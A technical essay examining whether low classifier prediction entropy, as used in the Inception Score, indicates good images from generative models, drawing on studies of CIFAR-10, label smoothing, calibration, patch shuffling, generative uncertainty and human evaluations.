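CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. These are good images, but their average prediction entropy is about 4.66 bits, which is closer to that of random pixels than to that of ImageNet photographs. A generator that reproduced CIFAR-10 perfectly would have the same average, and anyone who took high entropy as a sign of poor images would wrongly conclude that it was failing.

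Prediction entropy on noise is far below the maximum of 9.97 bits for 1,000 classes. The gap between real images and noise is 4.54 bits for ImageNet but only 1.85 bits for CIFAR-10, so the same network gives a much narrower range for distinguishing good CIFAR-10 generators from bad ones.

Barratt and Sharma attribute the high value for CIFAR-10 to the labels. CIFAR-10 has a single class for cats, while ImageNet has separate classes for different breeds, and the network divides the probability of "cat" among them. The effect could be larger for birds. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) counts 59 bird classes in ImageNet. If a network split all of its probability equally among those classes, its prediction would have an entropy of $\log_2 59 = 5.88$ bits.

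One can separate this kind of uncertainty from the rest. Let $g$ stand for a group of classes, such as all the birds. Then

$$H(y\mid x)=H(g\mid x)+\sum_g p(g\mid x)\,H(y\mid g,x)$$

The term $H(g\mid x)$ is the uncertainty about the group, and the sum is the uncertainty about the class within each group. Whether a picture shows a recognisable bird mainly affects the first term. An evaluator could therefore add up the probabilities of the 59 bird classes, do the same for the other groups, and compute the entropy of the totals. Barratt and Sharma used the 1,000 classes without grouping them, so readers can't tell from their figures how much of the 4.664 bits comes from uncertainty within groups.

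They also list the ten ImageNet classes with the most probability across CIFAR-10 images. Some fit well, such as airliner, container ship and moving van, while others, such as milk can and threshing machine, do not. (They gloss another, "sorrel", as a garden herb, but ImageNet's sorrel is a reddish-brown horse, which is a sensible answer for CIFAR-10's horses.)

Resolution is a likely second cause, although Barratt and Sharma don't discuss it. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 pixels, and the Inception network takes images of 299 × 299. Enlarging them spreads each original pixel over about 87 new ones, so the result is blurry and lacks the fine texture of an ImageNet photograph. The details depend on the software. The documentation for PyTorch's *inception_v3*, a widely used version of the network, describes enlarging the image to 342 pixels by smooth interpolation, then cropping it to the central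 299, which discards nearly a quarter of a square picture.

Small images need not be a problem for a classifier that was trained on small images. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke et al., 2015), which introduced Inception v3, compares networks trained on ImageNet at three input sizes, with the early layers adjusted so that all three needed about the same computation. Accuracy was 76.6% at 299 pixels, 76.4% at 151 and 75.2% at 79. These results suggest that an unfamiliar resolution does more harm than a low one, though they don't settle what happens with 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images, which have about a sixth as many pixels as the smallest inputs tested.

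### Subjects that the classifier has no class for

Human faces are a harder case than cats, because ImageNet has no class for a face or a person. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) examined how the Inception network classifies real and GAN-generated portraits. The most probable class was typically an accessory, such as "bow tie", "seat belt" or "mortarboard".

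*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* maps which parts of a generated portrait influence FID the most. On average, these parts lay outside the face, and in individual pictures they matched the area that an object of the most probable class would occupy. ImageNet has classes for cats but not for faces, and with pictures of cats the maps concentrated much more on the animal. FID uses the features just before the logits, and the class probabilities are computed from those features with one affine layer and a softmax, so prediction entropy probably depends on the same areas. If so, a portrait with a distorted face above a crisp bow tie could get a low entropy, and one with a flawless face in front of a plain wall could get a high entropy.

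Another of their experiments shows that these class predictions have little to do with the faces. They selected generated portraits so that each ImageNet class was the most probable one as often as among real portraits. This improved FID by 11.3%, but the same distance computed with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, improved by only 0.7%. The selection had changed how often classes such as bow tie and seat belt were predicted, without making the set of faces noticeably better.

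The Inception Score is also a poor guide to the quality of generated house numbers. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways of training a GAN on photographs of house numbers. FID fell from 39.95 for the worst method to 24.01 and 19.40 for the others, but the Inception Scores were 2.83, 3.01 and 3.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Chavdarova and colleagues attribute the low scores to the near absence of digits from ImageNet. FID compares the samples with real house numbers, so it can register an improvement even when no ImageNet class fits. For handwritten digits, the researchers used a classifier trained on MNIST instead, and all three methods scored between 8.5 and 8.7 out of a possible 10.

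### Networks with nearly the same accuracy

Two classifiers with the same classes and the same training data can still give different scores to the same images. Barratt and Sharma used three versions of the Inception network to compute the Inception Score of 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images and 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Score of CIFAR-10 images | Score of ImageNet images |
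|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v2 in TensorFlow | 75.6% | 11.237 | 63.0 |
| Inception v3 in PyTorch | 77.2% | 9.737 | 63.7 |
| Inception v3 in Keras | 77.7% | 10.852 | 65.9 |

Each column uses the same images, so the differences within it don't come from image quality. On CIFAR-10, the highest score is 15% above the lowest, and it comes from the least accurate network. The two v3 networks differ by only half a percentage point in accuracy but by 11.5% in score. The scores differ much less on ImageNet images, which the networks were trained to recognise.

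Barratt and Sharma attribute the variation in scores to small differences in the weights, which arise from randomness in training. That may be right, but the three networks also differ in version or software, so the table doesn't show how much retraining alone would change the score.

The logarithm of the score is marginal entropy minus mean prediction entropy, so the range from 9.737 to 11.237 corresponds to 0.21 bits in that difference. The scores don't show which of the two entropies changed. The three training methods of Chavdarova and colleagues scored 6.50, 6.61 and 6.67 on CIFAR-10, a range of 0.04 bits. The choice of network therefore changed the entropy difference about five times as much as the choice of training method did in that experiment. If one laboratory reports 6.67 and another reports 6.50 with a different network, the two scores can't be used to compare the generators.

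Using the same network for all the generators removes any shift that affects them equally. But a network may give better scores to one generator's textures or backgrounds, so a small difference between generators could reverse under another network. Checking this by scoring the stored images again with a second classifier takes little compute.

### Temperature and calibration

Equally accurate networks can give such different entropies because accuracy depends only on which class comes out on top. Dividing every logit by a positive number $T$, the temperature, preserves the order of the classes and changes the probabilities to

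$$p_T(y=j\mid x)=\frac{p(y=j\mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_k p(y=k\mid x)^{1/T}}$$

The earlier ten-class prediction gave 0.9 to one class and spread the rest evenly. Setting $T=2$ replaces each probability with its square root and then rescales. The square root of 0.9 is 0.949, and the nine square roots of 0.0111 also add up to 0.949, so the top class gets exactly 0.5. The entropy rises from 0.79 to 2.58 bits, although the picture and the label are unchanged. With $T=0.5$, the top class gets 0.9986 and the entropy drops to 0.02 bits.

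Changing the temperature can reverse the order of two images, which is more harmful than only stretching the scale. The even split between "4" and "9" has an entropy of 1 bit at both $T=1$ and $T=2$, because equal logits stay equal after the division. The image with 0.9 on one class has a lower entropy than the even split at $T=1$ but a higher one at $T=2$. The average entropies of two generators can also switch order if one tends to produce digits between two classes and the other produces digits with faint traces of many.

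Calibration offers a way to choose the temperature. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. An overconfident classifier is right less often than its probabilities imply, and an underconfident one more often. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $n$ labelled images into bins $B_j$ by the classifier's maximum softmax probability and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

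$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_j\frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_j)-\mathrm{conf}(B_j)\big|$$

Temperature scaling reduces this kind of mismatch by fitting $T$ on held-out, labelled real images. An evaluator can't fit $T$ on unconditional samples because they have no correct labels. Calibration therefore makes the entropy for real images easier to interpret, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier's confidence means the same thing for generated images.

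### Label smoothing

Some classifiers have high entropy because their training asked for it. In ordinary training the target is a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. A softmax can approach this target only if the gap between the correct logit and the others keeps growing, so training continues to push the network towards greater confidence. Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing to prevent this. It takes a share $\epsilon$ of the target away from the correct class $y$ and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

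$$q'(k)=(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y]+\frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With their settings of $\epsilon=0.1$ and $K=1{,}000$, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the other 999. Szegedy and colleagues don't give the entropy of this target, but it follows directly from the formula:

$$-0.9001\log_2 0.9001-999\times 0.0001\log_2 0.0001\approx 1.46\text{ bits}$$

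A network that recognised every photograph and matched its targets exactly would have an average prediction entropy of 1.46 bits, not zero. Almost all of this, 1.33 bits, comes from the 999 wrong classes.

Trained networks behave roughly this way on new images. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) trained the same ImageNet classifier with and without smoothing and measured how far the largest logit exceeded the average of the others on validation images. The theoretical gap with smoothing is about 9.1. The measured gaps with smoothing clustered around that value, and fewer were extreme than without smoothing.

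Label smoothing very probably raises the ImageNet value of 1.97 bits. It is part of the definition of Inception v3, and Kornblith and colleagues list it among the default settings for training Inception models. PyTorch describes its weights as ported from the original paper and gives their accuracy as 77.294%, close to the 77.2% that Barratt and Sharma measured for their PyTorch network. If their entropies come from such weights, most of the 1.97 bits comes from the training target rather than from uncertainty about what the photographs show. A typical prediction would then put about 90% of the probability on one class and spread the rest thinly over all the others, so it would be misleading to describe it as equivalent to four equally likely classes.

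The effect of label smoothing on entropy is hard to detect from a classifier's accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues found that smoothing improved accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. According to Kornblith and colleagues, the usual training recipe for ResNets and DenseNets, two other common families of ImageNet classifiers, leaves smoothing out. An evaluator who switched from Inception, which was trained with smoothing, to an ordinary ResNet should expect lower entropies for the same pictures.

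Label smoothing also raises entropy substantially when there are few classes. For ten classes and $\epsilon=0.1$, the smoothed target has an entropy of 0.72 bits, whereas Karuvally's digit classifier averaged 0.006 on real digits. Under a smoothed digit classifier, a good generator should average roughly 0.7 bits. An average near zero would be suspect, because the generated images would have made the classifier more confident than it was trained to be.

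### Newer classifiers

Early research on calibration found that image classifiers tended to be overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly with an expected calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level of confidence, its average top probability was about 77%.

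A lower top probability usually means a higher entropy, so the more accurate classifier could well give good photographs a worse score. Hekler and colleagues measured calibration error, not entropy, so their results suggest the direction of the change but not its size in bits. They didn't isolate the cause, but mention architecture, larger training sets and regularisation as candidates. Label smoothing is a form of regularisation, so it may be part of the explanation.

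Temperature scaling corrected most of the calibration error on ordinary photographs, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, but it was less reliable on corrupted ones. Hekler and colleagues tested the classifiers on ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. A temperature fitted on clean photographs raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth. Flawed generated images may resemble corrupted photographs more than clean ones, so a temperature that suits real images could be wrong for the samples that an evaluator most wants to detect.

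The older classifiers became more overconfident as the damage increased, because their confidence did not fall as fast as their accuracy. The newer ones' calibration changed much less, and ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even on severely altered images. This is some reason to prefer a newer classifier for scoring samples, since its confidence is less likely to stay high on images it can no longer recognise. The reason is weak, though, because a generator's mistakes can be quite different from fog or blur.

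The advantage also depended on the training data. After fine-tuning on four sets of medical images, the newer classifiers' calibration error grew with their classification error, which it had not done on ImageNet. On the medical images, the convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and the older ResNet, were better calibrated than the transformers. Someone who adapts an ImageNet classifier to X-rays therefore can't rely on findings about its confidence on photographs.

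### Choosing a classifier and reference points

A comparison should use the same classifier for every generator, with the same weights, software, preprocessing and temperature. The classifier should also be trained on the same dataset as the generator, so that its classes suit the images and their resolution is familiar. Barratt and Sharma recommend this, as do Zhou and colleagues, who followed a GAN as it trained on CIFAR-10. They found that the marginal entropy of its images under the Inception network kept oscillating. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the corresponding term of their own score fell steadily. They had also changed the formula, so the improvement may not be due to the classifier alone.

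A dataset without labels, like most collections of faces, provides no classes for training a classifier. One could label the faces by an attribute, such as whether the person is smiling, but a classifier's certainty about a smile would be weak evidence that the rest of the face is realistic. For these datasets, it is better to compare generated images with real ones using the features of a network like CLIP.

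Even with a suitable classifier, a value in bits needs reference points. The two most useful are the mean entropy of held-out real images, which is the target, and that of random noise, both measured with exactly the same set-up. An evaluator can then express a generator's position between them:

$$\frac{H_{\text{generated}}-H_{\text{real}}}{H_{\text{noise}}-H_{\text{real}}}$$

Suppose a generator's samples average 4.9 bits of entropy under Barratt and Sharma's network. If the generator was trained on CIFAR-10, that average is 13% of the way from the value for real images to the value for noise, which is fairly good. If it was trained on ImageNet, the average is 65% of the way, and most of its images are probably hard to recognise. A negative percentage means the samples have lower entropy than real images, which is a warning sign for the reasons given earlier.

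If the classifier's predictions do not have clearly higher entropy on noise than on real images, the classifier is unsuitable for measuring sample quality. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, since few trained generators produce anything like noise. Real images that have been blurred, or cut up and reassembled in the wrong order, are a harder test because they keep some of the features that the classifier responds to.

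## Whether low entropy agrees with human judgement and other quality measures

### A test with human annotators

Salimans and colleagues, who introduced the Inception Score, found the most direct evidence that confident predictions go with good images. They trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 and paid annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk to tell its images from real ones. The annotators correctly classified 78.7% of an even mix of real and generated images. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of generated images by Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%.

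Guessing would give 50%, so the filter removed about a quarter of the annotators' advantage over guessing. If their accuracy on the real images stayed the same, their accuracy on the generated images, which made up half the total, fell by 14.6 percentage points. Salimans and colleagues don't give the number of votes, but they collected 2,000 in a similar test on MNIST. If they collected as many here, the drop is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

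Still, this is a modest effect for such a severe filter. The researchers discarded 99 of every 100 generated images, yet the annotators were right almost three quarters of the time. The annotators were also not very good judges. The researchers were right on more than 95% of the unfiltered images, and suggest that the annotators were unfamiliar with CIFAR-10 or poorly motivated. The researchers don't report their own accuracy on the top 1%, so we don't know whether those images would have fooled a careful viewer. A test of the bottom 1% would have shown whether the score picks out bad images as well as good ones.

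The filter also used more than entropy. The researchers presumably ranked each image by its contribution to the Inception Score, which rewards low entropy but also favours images from classes that are rare in the set. Barratt and Sharma's figures for real CIFAR-10 images imply a marginal entropy of about 8 bits, 2 bits short of the maximum, so the classes were uneven enough for this preference to matter. The test covered only one dataset and one GAN from 2016.

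The original evidence for using the score to rank whole models is weaker. Salimans and colleagues removed their training techniques one at a time, scored each resulting model and looked at its images. They thought the score correlated well with visual quality. Real images scored highest, and models that had even partly collapsed scored low. But the models differed a lot, which made them easy to compare, and the researchers were judging models they had built themselves.

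To explain the agreement, they suggested that human vision is attuned to features that reveal what kind of object an image shows, and is probably less sensitive to local details that don't help with this. Training a classifier makes it respond to the same features. If this is right, people and classifiers should agree about whether an image contains a recognisable object, but a person can recognise an object in an image without finding the image realistic.

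### Correct parts in the wrong arrangement

The same GAN techniques, applied to ImageNet, produced animals with recognisable fur, eyes and noses but impossible anatomy, which a person notices immediately. Salimans and colleagues don't report the prediction entropy of these images, but other researchers have studied how classifiers respond to real photographs that have been cut up or scrambled.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that ignores arrangement by design. Their BagNet looks at small patches of the image separately, computes logits for each patch and averages them:

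$$l_j(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}l_j(\text{patch}_i)$$

Reordering the patches doesn't change the average, so it doesn't change the prediction entropy. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the correct class was among BagNet's five most probable for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. Even 17 × 17 patches reached 80.5%, which matched AlexNet, a network from 2012. Brendel and Bethge note that, for such a classifier, five unconnected wheels are better evidence of a bicycle than a normal photograph of one. A generator that produced loose wheels could therefore get a very low mean prediction entropy.

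BagNet is an extreme case, but its success shows that training on ImageNet labels does little to make a network learn how parts fit together. VGG-16, an ordinary network, behaved somewhat like BagNet when Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm that roughly preserves local features but destroys the overall shape. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled images much harder to recognise.

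Researchers disagree about which local features matter. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and found that networks tended to name the texture and people the shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the added textures covered the background too and contained pieces of outline, which favoured the texture answer. They removed one kind of information at a time instead. Smoothing away texture left a standard ResNet-50 with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting photographs into a grid and shuffling the pieces did far more damage if the pieces were small:

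| Viewer | Accuracy kept with 3 × 3 pieces | Accuracy kept with 6 × 6 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Nine large pieces leave a head or a wheel mostly intact, while 36 small ones break up these parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard network relies mainly on local shape. For generated images, this suggests that a malformed eye should affect a classifier's prediction more than a well-formed eye in the wrong place.

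The experiment gives some information about confidence as well as accuracy, because an answer had to pass a probability threshold to count as correct. Burgert and colleagues used 16 broad categories, added up the probabilities of the ImageNet classes in each, and required the right category to get more than half of the total. The standard ResNet-50 met this threshold for about 79% of the photographs when they were cut into nine pieces and shuffled. Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee low entropy. A prediction with 0.5 on one category and the rest spread evenly over the other 15 has an entropy of 2.95 bits out of a possible 4, so the entropy may have risen considerably without the answer counting as wrong. A ResNet-50 had also classified most of the photographs with great confidence before the shuffling, and predictions for typical photographs may be less robust.

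People did even better than the networks on the shuffled photographs. They saw each image for a fifth of a second and had to name its category, but were not asked whether it looked real. Surely no one would have mistaken nine shuffled pieces for an ordinary photograph. So a classifier that recognised objects exactly as people do would still give low entropy to some obviously unrealistic images. Better classifiers may make this problem worse, since ConvNeXtV2 and CLIP kept more of their accuracy than the standard ResNet-50 did.

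The effect depends on the network, and the Inception family may be less prone to it than most. According to *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025), most networks classify patch-shuffled images well, but Inception models, VGGs and a few others do not. Lower accuracy doesn't prove higher entropy, because a network can be confidently wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), for example, one object detector mistook a shark for an airplane, and still did so after the researchers had swapped random patches of the shark three times. In most categories, the detectors made the same prediction with similar confidence after such swaps.

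### Sorting one model's samples by class probability

Grathwohl and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 samples by classifier confidence and, separately, by density. Their network, described earlier, is both a classifier and a generative model, so it gives each of its own samples a class probability $p(y\mid x)$ and a log-density $\log p(x)$ (up to a constant).

Keeping the 10% of samples with the highest $p(y\mid x)$ gave an Inception Score of 8.76, compared with about 7.8 for unfiltered samples. Samples with high $p(y\mid x)$ had clearly centred objects. Ranking by $\log p(x)$ did not reliably improve the scores and mostly sorted the images by subject and background. The top 100 samples in this ranking were all automobiles, and within each class the samples with the highest density showed centred objects on white backgrounds.

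Using this result to support confidence as a measure of quality is partly circular. The Inception Score is higher when its classifier's predictions are confident, so choosing images by another classifier's confidence should raise the score if the two classifiers respond to similar features. Grathwohl and colleagues thought the improvement probably reflected shortcomings of the scores rather than true sample quality, but they had no human ratings to check this.

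Other results in the same work justify their caution. Their model had a better Inception Score than SNGAN, another generative model (a GAN), at 8.76 against 8.59, but a clearly worse FID, at 38.4 against 25.5. When they computed their model's Inception Score with different software, it was 7.13, a larger change than discarding nine tenths of the samples had made.

Preferring centred objects plausibly favours quality too, since a centred object is easier to recognise and often makes a better picture. But real photographs include objects at the edge of the frame or half hidden, so a filter that removes such images makes the set less like real data.

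### Filtering by disagreement between generators

More recent work on finding the bad images in a batch uses a different entropy, one that measures the generator's uncertainty instead of a classifier's. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, applied it to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until an image remains. Limited training data can't determine a model's weights exactly, so slightly different weights would be about as plausible. The researchers ask whether these plausible generators would turn the same noise into the same picture:

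1. Generate an image from noise $z$ with the original model.
2. Draw $M$ new sets of weights from a normal distribution centred on the trained ones. The distribution is wider for weights that can change without much effect on the training loss.
3. Generate another image from the same $z$ with each new set.
4. Turn every image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, using CLIP.
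5. Compute the variance $v_d$ of each coordinate $d$ of the embeddings, and from these the entropy of a normal distribution with those variances.

Written out, with a small constant $\sigma^2$ added to every variance, the entropy is

$$u(z)=\frac12\sum_d \ln\!\big[2\pi e\,(v_d+\sigma^2)\big]$$

It is low if all the images have nearly the same content and high if, for example, one shows a terrier, another a rug and a third nothing recognisable. Jazbec and colleagues use $M=5$ and vary only the weights in the model's last layer, which in one of their models are about 18,000 of the 500 million weights.

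This generative uncertainty differs from prediction entropy in what it can detect. Given a sharp picture of a dog that could belong to either of two breeds, a classifier would divide its probability between them, so the prediction entropy would be high. The generative uncertainty would be low if every plausible generator produced the same dog. A garbled image that the other generators would not reproduce has high generative uncertainty, but a classifier may still be confident about it. Neither measure would detect a fifth leg if the classifier ignored it and all the generators drew it. Generative uncertainty also requires the generator's weights and the original noise, whereas a classifier can score any image.

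To test the method, Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 ImageNet images, choosing a class at random for each, and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. They compared this set with a random 10,000 using FID, precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real images in a network's feature space, and it serves as a measure of fidelity. Recall reverses the roles to measure diversity, as the share of real images that fall within the region of the generated ones. The results for UViT, a diffusion model that produces 256 × 256 images, were as follows:

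| How they chose 10,000 of 12,000 images | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.46 | 60.94% | 73.82% |
| Lowest generative uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.14% | 71.92% |
| Highest realism score | 8.24 | 70.29% | 69.12% |
| Lowest rarity score | 8.37 | 67.21% | 67.76% |

Discarding the most uncertain sixth of the images improved FID by 17% and precision by 3.2 percentage points, but lowered recall by 1.9 points. The gains were smaller for ADM, an older diffusion model, whose FID improved from 11.31 to 10.14. Filtering by realism or rarity scores, which depend on how close a generated image is to real ones in feature space, improved precision more than filtering by generative uncertainty did, but lost more diversity. Ranking UViT's images by uncertainty and rarity together gave an FID of 7.56, better than either alone, which suggests that the two measures detect partly different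 faults.

This works only if the entropy describes the content of the images. *Diffusion Model Guided Sampling with Pixel-Wise Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (De Vita and Belagiannis, 2024) measures how much a diffusion model's output varies at each pixel when noise is added to a half-finished image and the model processes it again. The paper reports promising results in filtering out bad samples. In the comparison by Jazbec and colleagues, this filter had hardly any effect, with an FID of 9.20 for UViT, slightly better than random selection, and 11.39 for ADM, slightly worse. When Jazbec and colleagues computed their own uncertainty from pixels instead of CLIP embeddings, it mostly separated cluttered backgrounds from plain ones. Filtering by density did no better. Keeping the ADM images to which the model assigned the highest probability gave an FID of 11.86 and favoured simple pictures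 with clean backgrounds, much as Grathwohl and colleagues had found for their own model.

Generating five extra images at 50 steps each requires 250 runs of the network, on top of the 50 for the original image. Using fewer images and steps reduces this computation, and a single extra image with 25 steps still gave ADM an FID of 10.36.

This evidence is less circular than the comparison by Grathwohl and colleagues, because the filter uses CLIP and the evaluation doesn't reward confidence. It is also indirect, since no independent raters judged the images. The researchers found that the 25 images with the highest uncertainty had many flaws and were mostly hard to identify, while most of the 25 with the lowest uncertainty looked like textbook examples of their classes. They did not include a classifier's prediction entropy in the comparison, so it is unknown whether this measure, which takes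 much less computation, would have done as well.

The test with annotators is therefore still the best evidence for sorting a single model's samples by prediction entropy. It suggests that entropy is useful as a rough filter, for example to pick out the images most worth checking by eye. Where the classes are known, each class should be filtered separately. Jazbec and colleagues found that average uncertainty varied between classes, so a common threshold removed more of some classes than of others, and they attribute the loss of recall to this. Prediction entropy probably has the same problem, because some classes have many similar classes among the classifier's labels and others have none.

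### Comparing models by the usefulness of their images

Comparing two models is harder than sorting the output of one. In 2019, the best GANs had Inception Scores and FIDs that seemed to approach those of real images. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (2019), Ravuri and Vinyals tested whether generated images could replace real ones as training data. They swapped every photograph in the ImageNet training set for a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on the result, and measured its accuracy on real photographs. They called this accuracy the Classification Accuracy Score.

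| Training images | Size | Accuracy on real photographs | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 256 × 256 | 73.09% | 331.83 | 2.47 |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 × 256 | 42.65% | 109.39 | 11.78 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 × 256 | 54.83% | 43.44 | 38.05 |
| Real | 128 × 128 | 68.82% | 165.38 | 1.61 |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 × 128 | 40.64% | 71.31 | 4.22 |
| HAM | 128 × 128 | 54.05% | 17.02 | 46.05 |

BigGAN-deep was then one of the best GANs. At the larger size, training the classifier on its images lowered accuracy by 30.4 percentage points, or 41.6% of the original value. (The abstract gives this relative decrease as 27.9%, apparently because the figure was swapped with the one for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five most probable.) VQ-VAE-2 and HAM belong to other families of generative models, which are trained to give the training data a high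 probability. They scored much worse than BigGAN-deep on Inception Score and FID, but classifiers trained on their images were 12 to 13 percentage points more accurate than those trained on BigGAN-deep's.

The classes were equally or almost equally represented in these comparisons, so most of the difference in Inception Score probably comes from prediction entropy. The model whose images received more confident predictions thus produced less useful images. A further experiment varied BigGAN-deep's truncation setting, which restricts the random input to values near its average, producing cleaner but less varied images. Across several truncation levels, the correlation between Inception Score and the trained classifier's accuracy was −0.86. Ravuri and Vinyals attribute this to a lack of variety within each class, which does not lower the Inception Score.

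The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images misclassified every real photograph in four classes (balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula). An average over 1,000 classes can easily hide such failures. The classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images had no class with zero accuracy.

Accuracy on real photographs measures how useful generated images are as training data, which depends heavily on diversity, so these results don't show that VQ-VAE-2's images looked better than BigGAN-deep's. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator could mix good images with pure noise and still train a good classifier. The size of the loss also depends on the task: *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* had applied the same idea to MNIST a year earlier, and there training on the best GAN's digits lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Still, anyone who wants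 generated images as training data has good reason not to choose a generator by its mean prediction entropy.

### Comparing models by human judgement

Low entropy might still identify the models whose images look most realistic. Larger studies with human participants have since tested this for the scores that use the Inception network. For face generators, *HYPE* (2019) found almost no correlation between FID and how hard it was for people to spot generated images (a rank correlation of −0.029, where −1 would have been ideal). Faces are an unfavourable case because ImageNet has no class for them.

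Stein, Cresswell and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023). They collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants to evaluate 41 models trained on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each participant saw either a generated or a real image and had to decide which it was. The more often people were wrong about a model's images, the more realistic the researchers judged that model to be.

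None of the 17 measures they examined, which included the Inception Score, correlated strongly with these human error rates. Diffusion models produced the most realistic images on three of the four datasets and matched GANs on the fourth, a set of faces, but GANs often had better FIDs. The researchers found that the diffusion models had not gained realism by sacrificing diversity. One cause of the mismatch between FID and human judgement was the Inception network, which, as in the earlier study of portraits, responded mainly to whatever matched its most probable class, such as a single object in a bedroom.

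Stein and colleagues found the same narrow focus in a ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes. The ranking agreed with human judgement when they measured the Fréchet distance with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. Prediction entropy can't be computed directly from DINOv2, because a network trained without labels has no class probabilities. One would have to train a classifier on its features, and the choice of labels would again determine what affects the entropy.

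The older scores remain in use despite these results. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) says automated scores are standard and often indispensable where large human studies are impractical, though it lists much the same objections to FID and the Inception network.

### Better scores than real photographs, but worse images

By 2025, some diffusion models had a better FID than real photographs. In *Images Speak Louder Than Scores*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) generated 50 images for each ImageNet class with several leading models and found that the images in many classes still looked distorted or blurred. They rated every image with Q-Align, a vision-language model trained to assess image quality. A difference of 0.1 in Q-Align score is usually visible.

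They don't report prediction entropy, but the Inception Score gives an upper limit on it. Marginal entropy can't exceed $\log_2 1000 = 9.97$ bits, so the mean prediction entropy is at most $9.97-\log_2\mathrm{IS}$. With equal numbers of images per class, the true value should be close to this limit. For real photographs, the limit is 2.08 bits, slightly above the 1.97 bits that Barratt and Sharma measured directly.

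| Images | FID | Inception Score | Mean prediction entropy, at most | Q-Align rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.78 | 236.90 | 2.08 bits | 2.60 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 2.15 | 258.09 | 1.95 bits | 2.32 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 2.27 | 278.24 | 1.85 bits | 2.30 |
| LightningDiT | 1.35 | 295.30 | 1.76 bits | 2.26 |
| REPA | 1.42 | 305.70 | 1.71 bits | 2.36 |
| VAR-d30 | 1.97 | 334.70 | 1.58 bits | 2.35 |

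Samples from all five models have lower prediction entropy and clearly worse quality ratings than real photographs. LightningDiT has the best FID and the worst rating. Every model also scored below the real photographs on a second automatic quality rating, HyperIQA. So entropy below that of real images did not indicate better images here, as one would expect if the proper target is the entropy of real data.

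Ratings differ widely between classes, which the averages don't show. Shao and colleagues found that classes rated above 2.5 generally looked natural, while those below 2.0 were often distorted or blurred. Espresso makers were among the worst, with a rating of about 2.0 for DiT-XL/2's images, compared with 2.77 for real photographs.

Classifier-free guidance, which all the models in the table use, may be part of the explanation. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the requested class and another without it, then moves further in the direction of the difference. This suppresses images that don't fit the class, which presumably lowers prediction entropy, but it can also distort the image. For espresso makers, the rating rose from 2.03 without guidance to 2.12 with a little guidance, then fell to 1.54 at the strongest setting. Shao and colleagues noticed that guidance made the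 model overproduce a blurry style that is rare in the training photographs.

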